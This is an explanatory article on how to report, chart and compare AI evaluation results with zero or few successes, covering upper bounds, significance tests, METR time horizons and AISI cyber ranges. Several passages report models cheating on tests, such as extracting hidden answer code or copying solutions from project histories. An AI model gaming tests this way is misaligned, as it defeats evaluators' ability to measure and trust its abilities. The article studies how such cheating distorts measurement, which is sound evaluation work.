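A false success matters more when the success rate is near zero, because it can be the only success in the results. Some false successes come from grader errors. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, an agent that can't do the task at all still has an 18% chance of at least one recorded success in 20 attempts, and would have about ten in 1,000. Results from such a grader can't show that a success rate is below 1% unless someone checks the successes by hand, which usually takes little time because there are few of them.

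Guessing has the same effect. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99.7% chance of getting at least one of 20 right, so the baseline is 25%, not zero. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance of at least one correct answer in 20 guesses is only 2%.

A model may also have seen the answer during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible, OpenAI found. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Artificial Analysis dropped another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent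 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, showed how much the treatment of cheating can matter when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

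| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR also believes the prompt and the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions should state clearly what is forbidden.

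Suppose that an agent cheated in three of its 20 attempts and failed the other 17. Counting the three as failures gives 0 of 20 and an upper bound of 13.9% on the success rate, while discarding them gives 0 of 17 and a bound of 16.2%. Counting them as failures is fair in a contest with rules. As a measure of ability, it has the same flaw as counting broken sandboxes as failures, because an agent that cheats may never have tried to solve the task honestly. The 16.2% is therefore the better bound on honest success, provided that the agent didn't cheat mainly on tasks it could have solved. If the evaluation is about hacking, the three attempts should be reported separately, because breaking out of a test environment may itself demonstrate hacking ability.

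## How should a zero appear in a table or a chart?

Most readers of an evaluation never open its log and see only one cell in a table or one point on a chart. What they conclude from the baseline's 20 failures therefore depends on how the evaluator presents those failures.

### What a table cell leads a reader to believe

| Cell | What a reader may conclude | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The model can't do these tasks | The cell looks the same after 3 failures or 3,000 |
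| 0.0 ± 0.0 | The success rate is zero, measured precisely | The ± 0.0 comes from a formula that breaks down here |
| – | The model scored zero, or nobody ran it | Dashes have no agreed meaning |
| (blank) | Nobody ran it, or someone lost the result | A real result disappears |
| 0/20 (95% upper bound 13.9%) | Nothing succeeded in 20 attempts, and the success rate could still be as high as about 14% | The cell takes more room |

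The "0.0 ± 0.0" entry is the worst of these because it looks the most careful. If a column is too narrow for both the upper bound and the number of attempts, the evaluator should keep the number of attempts, since a reader who knows there were 20 can estimate the bound with the rule of three.

National statistical offices have the same problem when a survey finds nobody in some category. The National Statistical Office of Thailand's *มาตรฐานการนำเสนอสถิติ*, a standard for statistical tables, uses a separate mark for this, a zero with a small raised w for "warning". In its example, a labour survey from early 2024 found no clerks working as members of a cooperative group. The mark means that the survey found none in its sample, though Thailand may have had some. A plain 0 is correct if the table describes only the sample. By the same logic, "0 of 20" needs no warning because it only describes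 the 20 attempts, but "0%" needs one when it is an estimate of the success rate.

Borrowing these symbols for an AI evaluation would be a mistake, because their meanings differ between countries. In Brazil's *Conventions* (2026), a dash means an exact zero and "0" means a small positive number that has been rounded to zero. The British Analysis Function's *Using symbols and shorthand* (2022) reserves "0" for an exact zero. It also advises against "NA", which could mean "not available" or "not applicable", although Thailand uses "n.a." for "not available". In the UN Statistics Division's *Explanatory notes*, three dots can mean "not available" or "not applicable".

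Short phrases avoid the problem. They also work better with screen readers, which have trouble with symbols such as asterisks and daggers, according to the Analysis Function.

| What happened | Table entry |
|---|---|
| All 20 attempts were valid and failed | 0/20 (95% upper bound 13.9%) |
| 15 attempts failed and 5 errored | 0/15 (95% upper bound 18.1%), 5 errored |
| All 20 attempts errored | no valid attempts (20 errored) |
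| Nobody ran the model | not run |
| The tasks need images and the model reads only text | not applicable |

In a spreadsheet that other people will analyse, the successes, valid attempts, errored attempts and upper bound should each have their own column, with remarks in a notes column. The Analysis Function warns against putting a marker in a cell that holds a number, because a program adding up the column will then skip that cell. Separate columns also prevent a common error, in which a spreadsheet program with American settings reads "3/20" as the 20th of March.

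### Rounding one success down to nothing

A model that succeeds once in 400 attempts has an observed rate of 0.25%. Rounding this to a whole percentage gives 0%, which hides the fact that the model can sometimes do the task. A single success can round to zero in any evaluation with more than 200 attempts if the table uses whole percentages, or more than 2,000 if it uses one decimal place. Python's standard formatting also prints 1 of 200, which is exactly 0.5%, as 0%, because it rounds ties to the nearest even digit.

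Geologists face the same choice when they report trace elements. An older US Geological Survey table of rock analyses used N for an element that the laboratory did not detect and L for one that was present but below the stated detection limit. An evaluation with 0 successes in 400 attempts corresponds to N, and one with 1 success in 400 is closer to L.

The simplest remedy is to print the count, as in "1/400 (0.25%)". If there is room only for a percentage, 1 of 400 can be accurately reported as "<0.5%" but not as "0%". For 0 of 400, however, "<0.5%" is wrong if readers will take it as a bound on the success rate, because the upper bound is 0.75%. Upper bounds should be rounded up, so the 18.1% bound for 0 of 15 becomes 19% in a table of whole numbers.

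Scores with partial credit are harder to report because there may be no count to print. In the ARC-AGI-3 launch table, a column with the number of levels completed would have shown whether Grok-4.20's 0.00% was an exact zero.

### A visible mark at zero

In a bar chart, a model that scored zero has a bar of no height, so it looks the same as a model nobody tested. The usual error bar doesn't help, because it also has no length when the score is zero. If the error bar has end caps, they appear as a short dash on the axis, which a reader could mistake for a very precise measurement.

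A better design puts a marker, such as a dot or an open circle, at 0%, draws a line from it to the upper bound, and prints "0/20" beside it. The chart should show the words "not run" in the same position, with no marker, for a model nobody ran.

The error bar for a zero extends only upward because a success rate can't be negative. Error bars for small positive rates are also lopsided. For 3 successes in 20 attempts, the observed rate is 15% and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%, so the bar extends 9.8 points below the marker and 21.0 points above it. Plotting programs accept a separate length for each side, but many scripts pass a single standard error and get a symmetric bar.

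A chart by Bowyer and colleagues includes the zero-width intervals from LangChain's tool-use benchmark. A reader glancing at it could mistake these for the most certain results, or assume that nobody had calculated intervals for those models. Bowyer and colleagues prevent this by giving the number of questions in the caption and describing the intervals there as invalid. They also plot better intervals for comparison. Readers of a leaderboard that printed only the ordinary intervals could easily make either mistake.

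### Upper limits as downward arrows

When astronomers look for a source of radiation and detect nothing, they usually report an upper limit on its brightness. On a chart, they often draw an arrow pointing down from the limit to show that the true value lies below it. *The First Fermi-LAT Catalog of Sources Above 10 GeV* (2013), a list of objects seen by a gamma-ray space telescope, plots a 95% upper limit wherever the signal in an energy band is too weak.

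*TeV Gamma-Ray Emission in the DA 495 Region from HAWC Observations* (2026) marks each upper limit in its tables with "(UL)" and gives the confidence level, 90%. For one source, J1958, the limits at the three lowest energies are 18.27, 9.94 and 12.90, while the six measured values at higher energies range from 0.79 to 4.64. A reader who missed the label would think the source was brightest at the three energies where the telescope didn't detect it.

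The same thing can happen with AI evaluations. A model that failed all five attempts would have its arrow at 45%, far above the 15% for a model that solved 3 of 20. If the arrow starts from an ordinary dot, the less tested model looks better. The arrow therefore needs its own symbol and a printed count.

*On Computing Upper Limits to Source Intensities* (2010) points out that astronomers use "upper limit" in two senses. Some mean the upper end of a confidence interval, which exists whether or not they detected the source. Others mean a limit that depends on the detection threshold and applies to a source they did not detect. A model with 3 successes in 20 attempts has an upper bound of 34.4% in the first sense, but an arrow would hide the fact that it succeeded. Arrows should mark only models with no successes.

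The names of settings in plotting software are also easy to misread. In Matplotlib, a widely used Python library, switching on `uplims` makes the bar run from the data point towards lower values, according to the manual page *Including upper and lower limits in error bars*. The baseline's data point must therefore be at 13.9%, because at 0% the bar would point to negative success rates.

For readers who don't know the astronomers' arrow convention, a marker at 0% with a line going up is easier to understand because it shows both the observed result and the upper bound. They could also mistake the arrow for a falling score. The arrow works better on a logarithmic axis, where 0% has no position.

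### Zeros on a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% are evenly spaced and zero would be infinitely far down. Plotting software typically leaves a zero out or places it below the visible range, often without a warning.

Leaving zeros out makes weak models look stronger than they are. Suppose many agents with a 1% success rate each attempt 20 tasks, and the evaluator plots only those with at least one success. The plotted agents have an average observed rate of 5.5%. For agents with a 5% success rate, that average is 7.8%. A fivefold improvement now looks like a 1.4-fold one, because far more of the weaker agents were left out. If the weaker agents are the older ones, the trend line starts too high and rises too slowly.

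Some analysts instead add a small constant to every score so that every score has a logarithm. The constant then determines the trend. Suppose the baseline's result of 0 of 20 is followed a year later by a result of 3 of 20. Adding 1 percentage point turns the scores into 1% and 16%, which is four doublings, or one every three months. Adding 0.01 points to the same scores gives 0.01% and 15.01%, or one doubling about every five weeks.

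There are several honest ways to draw such a chart:

- Put a downward arrow at the upper bound, with the count beside it.
- Add a narrow strip below the logarithmic area, labelled "no successes", and put a marker there for each zero.
- Break the axis visibly and mark 0% below the break. Distances across the break mean nothing, so no trend line should cross it.
- Use a square-root axis, which spreads out small values but still has a place for zero.

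The strip is useful when there are many zeros, because arrows from several models would overlap. It works best if the upper bounds also appear in the main area, since 0 of 5 and 0 of 500 look identical in the strip. If all the positive rates are between 5% and 50%, an ordinary linear axis is enough.

A fitted trend should include the zeros too. *Statistical Methods for Astronomy* (2012) treats non-detections as left-censored data, in which every object is included but some have only an upper limit. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) fits a line to such data by multiplying the probabilities of the detected points by those of the undetected ones. AI evaluators can do this more simply because they know the counts. If a candidate trend gives the baseline a success rate of θ, its likelihood is multiplied by (1 − θ)²⁰, the chance of 20 failures.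 This heavily penalizes a trend passing through 20% but barely affects one passing through 1%.

It is also a mistake to fit the line through the bound itself, as if the baseline had scored 13.9%. *Beetroots* (2025), which describes a method for mapping conditions in interstellar gas, criticises a similar treatment of upper limits because it pulls estimates towards the limit, even though much lower values are equally consistent with it. The paper also warns that discarding the limits loses information and could damage the results.

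### Redrawing the baseline beside a model with 3 of 20

With ordinary error bars, a chart of the two models would show a bar at 15% with a line from −0.6% to 30.6%, and an empty space for the baseline. A better version has these features:

- a linear vertical axis labelled "Tasks solved (%)"
- an open circle at 0% for the baseline and a filled one at 15% for the new model
- a 95% Wilson interval for each, from 0% to 16.1% and from 5.2% to 36.0%
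- the counts "0/20" and "3/20" printed above the lines

The baseline's line ends at 16.1%, not 13.9%, because both models' intervals need the same two-sided method. The two lines overlap, but that alone does not show whether the models differ.

```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
from scipy.stats import binomtest

results = [("Baseline", 0, 20), ("New model", 3, 20)]
fig, ax = plt.subplots()

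for x, (name, s, n) in enumerate(results):
    rate = 100 * s / n
    ci = binomtest(s, n).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
    below = max(rate - 100 * ci.low, 0)   # avoids a tiny negative length
    above = 100 * ci.high - rate
    ax.errorbar(x, rate, yerr=[[below], [above]], fmt="o", capsize=4,
                color="black", markerfacecolor="black" if s else "white")
    ax.annotate(f"{s}/{n}", (x, 100 * ci.high), xytext=(0, 6),
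                textcoords="offset points", ha="center")

ax.set_xticks(range(len(results)), [r[0] for r in results])
ax.set_xlim(-0.5, len(results) - 0.5)
ax.set_ylim(-2, 45)   # leaves room for the whole marker at 0%
ax.set_ylabel("Tasks solved (%)")
plt.show()
```

The caption has to supply what the drawing can't:

> The chart shows the share of 20 tasks that each model solved, with one attempt per task. The baseline solved none (open circle) and the new model solved three. Vertical lines show two-sided 95% Wilson intervals, which are 0% to 16.1% for the baseline and 5.2% to 36.0% for the new model. The intervals treat the tasks as independent draws from a larger pool. All 40 attempts were valid.

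If the sandbox had broken during five of the baseline's attempts, the label would be "0/15" and the line would reach 20.4%. The last sentence of the caption would then say that five baseline attempts errored and were left out of the chart.

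## How can a zero be compared with another result?

Suppose a baseline model solves none of 20 tasks and a new model solves three of them. This doesn't necessarily mean that the new model can do the tasks and the baseline can't, because neither result would be surprising if both models had a success rate of 7.5%. At that rate, the baseline would solve none 21% of the time, and the new model would solve three or more 19% of the time.

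### Fisher's exact test

A significance test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference. Fisher's exact test suits small counts because it doesn't use the normal approximation. For 3 of 20 against 0 of 20, it works as follows:

1. There are three successes among 40 attempts. If the models are equally good, the successes are equally likely to fall on any three of the 40.
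2. The chance that all three fall among the new model's 20 attempts is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38, or 0.115.
3. The opposite result, three successes for the baseline and none for the new model, would have been just as striking. Its chance is also 0.115, so the two-sided p-value is 0.23.

With 20 attempts per model, four successes against none give a p-value of 0.11, and five give 0.047. With 25 or more attempts per model, it takes six successes against none to get below 0.05. If the two models are equally good, each success is then almost equally likely to come from either one, so five successes would all come from the same model about one time in 16, or 0.06.

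A p-value of 0.23 does not show that the models are equally good. Suppose the baseline can never succeed and the new model has a success rate of 15%. With 20 attempts each, the new model will reach the five successes needed for significance only 17% of the time, so the test will usually miss a real difference. With 50 attempts each, the new model needs six successes and will reach them 78% of the time.

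Extra attempts by the baseline alone also help. If the baseline had failed 33 tasks instead of 20, the p-value would be 0.049. The evaluator must plan those attempts in advance, because adding attempts until the p-value drops below 0.05 invalidates the test.

### Two models on the same tasks

Fisher's test treats the 40 attempts as independent, which is right when the two models attempt separate sets of tasks. When they attempt the same tasks, the exact McNemar test is better. It uses only the tasks that exactly one model solved. If the models are equally good, each of those tasks is equally likely to have been solved by the new model or the baseline.

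In the example, the new model solved all three of the remaining tasks. The chance of that is 1/8, and doubling it for the opposite result gives a p-value of 0.25. Five such tasks give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so the new model needs to solve six tasks to get below 0.05 when the baseline solves none. The p-value is the same whether the six are out of 20 tasks or 2,000.

Bowyer and colleagues explain that testing two models on the same tasks usually makes a comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between tasks partly cancel out. When one model solves no tasks, there are none that both solved, so the evaluator gains little from pairing the results.

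When models attempt each task several times, the result of a comparison can depend on whether attempts or tasks are counted. Suppose each model makes ten attempts at each of the 20 tasks. The new model succeeds ten times, always on the same task, and the other model never succeeds. Fisher's test on 10 of 200 against 0 of 200 gives a p-value of 0.002. This is strong evidence about that task, but the models don't differ on the other 19, and McNemar's test on tasks gives a p-value of 1. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about new tasks should count tasks rather than attempts.

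### An interval for the difference

The observed difference is 15 percentage points, and an interval shows how far it could be from the truth. Newcombe's method builds one from the two models' Wilson intervals. If the new model has observed rate p₁ and limits l₁ and u₁, and the baseline has p₀, l₀ and u₀, the ends are

lower = (p₁ − p₀) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − p₀)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₀) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₀ − l₀)²)

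Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference between 3 of 20 and 0 of 20 runs from −3.8 to 36.0 percentage points. The Wald interval is too narrow because it treats the standard error of a baseline with no successes as zero. For 4 of 20 against 0 of 20, it runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points and excludes a difference of zero, although Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.11.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend posterior sampling instead. A program draws a success rate for each model from its posterior, subtracts the other model's rate from the new model's, and repeats this thousands of times. With uniform priors, the middle 95% of the differences lies between about −3 and 33 percentage points. The same draws give a 94.7% probability that the new model has the higher success rate.

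| New model (baseline 0/20) | Fisher p-value | McNemar p-value | Newcombe interval (points) | Probability that the new model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | −3.8 to 36.0 | 94.7% |
| 4/20 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.1 to 41.6 | 97.6% |
| 5/20 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 3.8 to 46.9 | 99.0% |
| 6/20 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 7.7 to 51.9 | 99.6% |

The 94.7% probability that the new model is better looks much stronger than a p-value of 0.23. They differ partly because the p-value counts both directions and partly because of the priors. According to Bowyer and colleagues, Altham showed in 1969 that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors, which in effect add a success to the baseline's record and a failure to the new model's. The probability that the baseline is at least as good is 11.5% with those priors, exactly the one-sided p-value, and 5.3% with uniform priors.

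Three successes are too few under every method, but whether four or five are enough depends on the method, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. The table also shows why overlapping error bars are a poor test. At 5 of 20, the new model's Wilson interval starts at 11.2%, which is below the baseline's upper limit of 16.1%, so the intervals overlap even though Fisher's p-value is below 0.05.

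### "Times better" than zero

The new model's success rate divided by the baseline's is 15%/0%, which has no finite value. The odds ratio has the same problem. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the odds ratio is (3/17)/(0/20).

A common fix for the zero is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, which makes the odds ratio (3.5/17.5)/(0.5/20.5), or 8.2. But adding 0.1 gives 36, and adding 1 gives 4.7, so the size of the ratio depends largely on the constant. Any report of the 8.2 should include its usual 95% interval, which runs from 0.4 to 170.

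A lower bound on the ratio needs no added constant. Let r be the new model's success rate divided by the baseline's. If both rates are low and both models make the same number of attempts, any given success belongs to the new model with probability r/(1 + r). The chance that all s successes belong to it is (r/(1 + r))^s. Setting this to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound

r = 1/(0.05^(−1/s) − 1), or roughly s/3 − 1/2

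For three successes against none, the lower bound on the ratio of success rates is 0.58, so the new model could be worse than the baseline. For six successes the bound is 1.5, and for 30 it is 9.5. Someone who sees 30 successes in 1,000 attempts against none in 1,000 can therefore write "at least nine times the baseline's success rate".

For odds ratios, the standard method is to find the values that Fisher's test does not reject. In the example, the lower bound is 0.61. This code reproduces the figures:

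```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binomtest, fisher_exact
from scipy.stats.contingency import odds_ratio

s1, s0, n = 3, 0, 20                       # new model, baseline, attempts each
table = [[s1, n - s1], [s0, n - s0]]

fisher = fisher_exact(table)[1]            # 0.23
mcnemar = binomtest(3, 3, 0.5).pvalue      # 0.25: 3 of the 3 tasks that differ

# Newcombe interval for the difference: -0.038 to 0.360
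p1, p0 = s1 / n, s0 / n
c1 = binomtest(s1, n).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
c0 = binomtest(s0, n).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
low = p1 - p0 - np.hypot(p1 - c1.low, c0.high - p0)
high = p1 - p0 + np.hypot(c1.high - p1, p0 - c0.low)

# Posterior sampling: about -0.03 to 0.33
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
diff = (rng.beta(1 + s1, 1 + n - s1, 1_000_000)
        - rng.beta(1 + s0, 1 + n - s0, 1_000_000))
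credible = np.percentile(diff, [2.5, 97.5])

# One-sided lower bound on the odds ratio: 0.61
bound = odds_ratio(table).confidence_interval(0.95, alternative="greater").low
```

### Two solved problems out of 68

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released a benchmark in September 2026 on which most models scored zero. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still unsolved in August. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports one attempt per conjecture by each of five models, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

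Fisher's test and McNemar's test both give a p-value of 0.50 for 2 successes in 68 attempts against 0 in 68. A model with a true success rate of 2.9%, the rate observed for Astra, would fail all 68 attempts 13% of the time. The upper bound on each of the other models' success rates is 4.3%, which is higher than Astra's observed rate.

How much pooling the four zeros helps depends on whether the evaluator picked out Astra beforehand. If all five models were equally good, a conjecture that only one of them solved would be Astra's with probability 1/5, and two such conjectures would both be Astra's with probability 1/25, or 0.04. If the evaluator didn't pick out Astra beforehand, the relevant figure is the probability that the same model, whichever it was, solved both, which is 0.20.

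Even the count of two solutions depended on a decision about the budget. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545–572 each at its actual prices. Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded a third solution, to problem 1, because it had cost $405. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because the model paced its work using an incorrect budget display. If the third solution were counted, the Fisher p-value would be 0.24.

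A single proof that passes the checker is enough to show, without a significance test, that an AI system can solve an open problem of this kind within the budget. It also acts as a positive control for the other models' attempts at that problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source by 29 October, so those 17 are solvable, though not necessarily for $300.

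Repeated attempts at the same problems are better evidence of whether Astra is better than the other models. Counting later attempts with larger budgets and other agent set-ups, Astra solved problem 74 in 6 of 6 attempts and problem 126 in 4 of 4. A fair comparison leaves out the first solution to each problem, because that solution drew attention to the problem. Astra then has 5 successes in 5 attempts at problem 74 and 3 in 3 at problem 126, while each of the other four models failed its one attempt at each problem. If all nine attempts at problem 74 had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that the five successes would all be Astra's is 1 in 126. For problem 126, it is 1 in 35. The set-ups differed, but all ten solutions cost less than $300.

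| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can an AI system solve such a problem for $300? | one verified proof | yes |
| How often does Astra solve one? | 2 of 68 | 0.8% to 10.1% (Wilson) |
| Does Astra have a higher success rate than Sol on such problems? | 2 of 68 against 0 of 68 | unsettled (p = 0.50) |
| Is Astra better than the earlier models at problems 74 and 126? | repeated attempts | very probably |
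| Can Sol solve any such problem? | 0 of 68 | unsettled, with a success rate of up to 4.3% |

Astra's total of five solved problems across all attempts should not be compared with the other models' zeros, because Astra made far more attempts. Those attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) excludes the extra solutions from the score for this reason. Astra also set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, which is separate evidence that it is stronger at mathematics.

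Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average, which is $300 divided by 3%. With only two successes, the plausible range is about $3,000 to $37,000. Sol's cost per solution has only a lower bound, about $7,000, because its success rate could be from 0% to 4.3%.

Epoch AI also suggests that a later model is presumably weaker if it fails a problem that an earlier one solved. This inference is reasonable for problem 74, which Astra solved every time. But Astra solved problem 548 in only one of three attempts, and a model with that success rate would have a two-in-three chance of failing a single attempt.

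### Zeros in a fitted curve

Researchers often compare many models by fitting a curve to all the results. Logistic regression, the usual method for successes and failures, works with log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which are 0 at a success rate of 50% and fall without limit as the rate approaches zero. The fitted log-odds are the ones that make the data most likely. If a model fails all 20 attempts, log-odds of −2 give that result a probability of 8%, −4 gives 70% and −6 gives 95%. A lower value always fits better, so there is no finite estimate, a problem statisticians call separation. Software may stop at a large negative number that depends on its settings, usually with a very large standard error.

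A penalty on extreme values, or equivalently a prior, produces a finite estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the penalty. The table uses normal priors on the log-odds, centred on a success rate of 50%.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable log-odds after 0 of 20 | Corresponding success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | 10.6% |
| 2 | −3.2 | 4.0% |
| 5 | −4.7 | 0.9% |
| 10 | −5.8 | 0.3% |

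METR's time horizon comes from a fit of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give a model's chance of solving a task that takes a person time t as

σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. If a model fails every task, the fit keeps improving as h shrinks towards zero, so its horizon can't be plotted on a logarithmic chart. If a model solves every short task and fails every longer one, the best slope is infinitely steep, and h could be anywhere between the lengths of the longest solved task and the shortest failed one.

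Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on β², as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. The penalty kept the slope finite but could not have produced a horizon for a model with no successes, because an almost flat curve close to zero can fit such a model's results nearly perfectly. The penalty was a mistake that made all the curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

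Another option is to give all models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, a model needs only one success and one failure to have a finite horizon, but a model with no successes still has no finite horizon.

### How METR measures weak models

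METR's main solution was to add easier tasks. Kwa and colleagues began with 97 tasks from a suite called HCAST, which take people from one minute to 30 hours, and seven eight-hour research tasks from RE-Bench. GPT-3 solved none of them. They then wrote 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. GPT-3 solved 65% of these and GPT-2 solved 40%, which let them estimate a horizon for both models, including one of two seconds for GPT-2.

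Kwa and colleagues did not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks, because its context window was too short for METR's agent software. They entered zeros for it instead, because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero. Entering failures for attempts that nobody ran is normally a bad idea, but they disclosed it and found that removing the zeros had a negligible effect on later results.

The weak models' horizons are still less certain than a point on a chart suggests. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can guess correctly 25% of the time, and the fit doesn't account for guessing. The suite also has few tasks between the short ones and those that take several minutes. GPT-3.5 solved 95% of the short tasks but only 1% of the HCAST tasks, so most of the drop in its success rate happens in that gap, and the data can't show exactly where. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3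 and GPT-3.5 when it expanded its suite, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reuses their old estimates.

A zero at one task length can also distort the curve of a much stronger model. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none in the two-to-four-hour range. Kwa and colleagues report that it solved some tasks longer than four hours, so the zero probably reflects the small number of tasks in that range more than a limit on the task length the model could handle.

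When easier tasks are not available, an evaluator can still give an upper bound on the horizon. Suppose each of the baseline's 20 tasks takes a person one hour. Its success rate at that length is then at most 13.9%. To convert this into a horizon, the evaluator has to use a slope from other models. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeed 50% of the time. With slopes in that range, the baseline's 50% horizon is at most about 6 to 10 minutes, and the data give no lower bound.

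## What can be measured when no attempt succeeds?

After 20 failures, the baseline's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 13.9%, and more attempts narrow that range slowly. Evaluators can often learn more by recording how far each attempt got, testing parts of a task separately, letting a person help the agent, or measuring very small probabilities directly. These methods require assumptions that a plain count of successes doesn't, and some have badly underestimated what models can do.

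### Counting the steps of a failed attempt

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators test attacks. UK AISI built one called The Last Ones, in which an attack on a company network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never completed the attack but averaged 16 steps.

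Finished attacks alone barely separate the two models (3 of 10 against 0 of 10, Fisher's test p = 0.21). The older models never finished an attack, so only step counts can distinguish the stronger ones from the weaker ones.

But an average of 16 steps doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 had half the ability it needed. Some steps are much harder than others, and an attack succeeds only if the model gets through all of them in one attempt. Very different patterns produce the same average:

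| Pattern | Average steps | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt stops at a barrier after step 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Each step succeeds 95.3% of the time, and the first failure ends the attempt | 16 | 21% |
| Half the attempts finish, and half fail at the first step | 16 | 50% |

Ten failures put the upper bound on Opus 4.6's success rate at 25.9%, which makes the 50% pattern implausible. They don't rule out a 21% success rate, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row 9% of the time.

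Averages can also mislead when some attempts succeed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. If its three finished attacks count as 32 steps each, its other seven attempts averaged about 18, two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the six-step gap between the models therefore comes from three attempts. A table of how many attempts reached each step would show this.

Such a table also shows how thoroughly the evaluation tested each part of the task. Suppose the baseline's 20 tasks all have three stages, and that 12 attempts pass the first stage, three pass the second and none passes the third. The upper bound on the success rate for whole tasks is still 13.9%. However, only three attempts reached the last stage, so the success rate there could be as high as 63%. A new model that was better only at the early stages might therefore start solving whole tasks.

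AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure did not necessarily mean it was weak with industrial equipment. A later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

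Step counts depend heavily on the token limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing power used on an attempt doubled, with no plateau observed. In the April tests, models were still progressing at the limit of 100 million tokens. Two of the older models had a limit of only 10 million, so a fair comparison has to use every model's step count at 10 million tokens.

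Partial scores usually make the error bar usable again, because attempts that end at different steps get different scores. But if all ten attempts stop after step 16, the standard error is zero again.

### Multiplying milestone probabilities

Step counts don't estimate the chance of finishing. The milestone method does, and it can give an estimate even when that chance is tiny. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues introduced it for AI agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). It works as follows:

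1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, prepare a starting state in which the earlier ones are already complete. The work in it can come from a human-written solution or from an earlier run in which the agent passed those milestones.
3. Run the agent several times from each starting state.
4. Multiply the success rates. With three milestones, the estimate for the whole task is P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

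Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs the whole task 400 times has a 96% chance of seeing no successes. If she instead makes 100 runs at each milestone, she will see about ten passes at each, and the product of the four pass rates will have a standard error of about 60% of the true value, which is imprecise but gives the order of magnitude.

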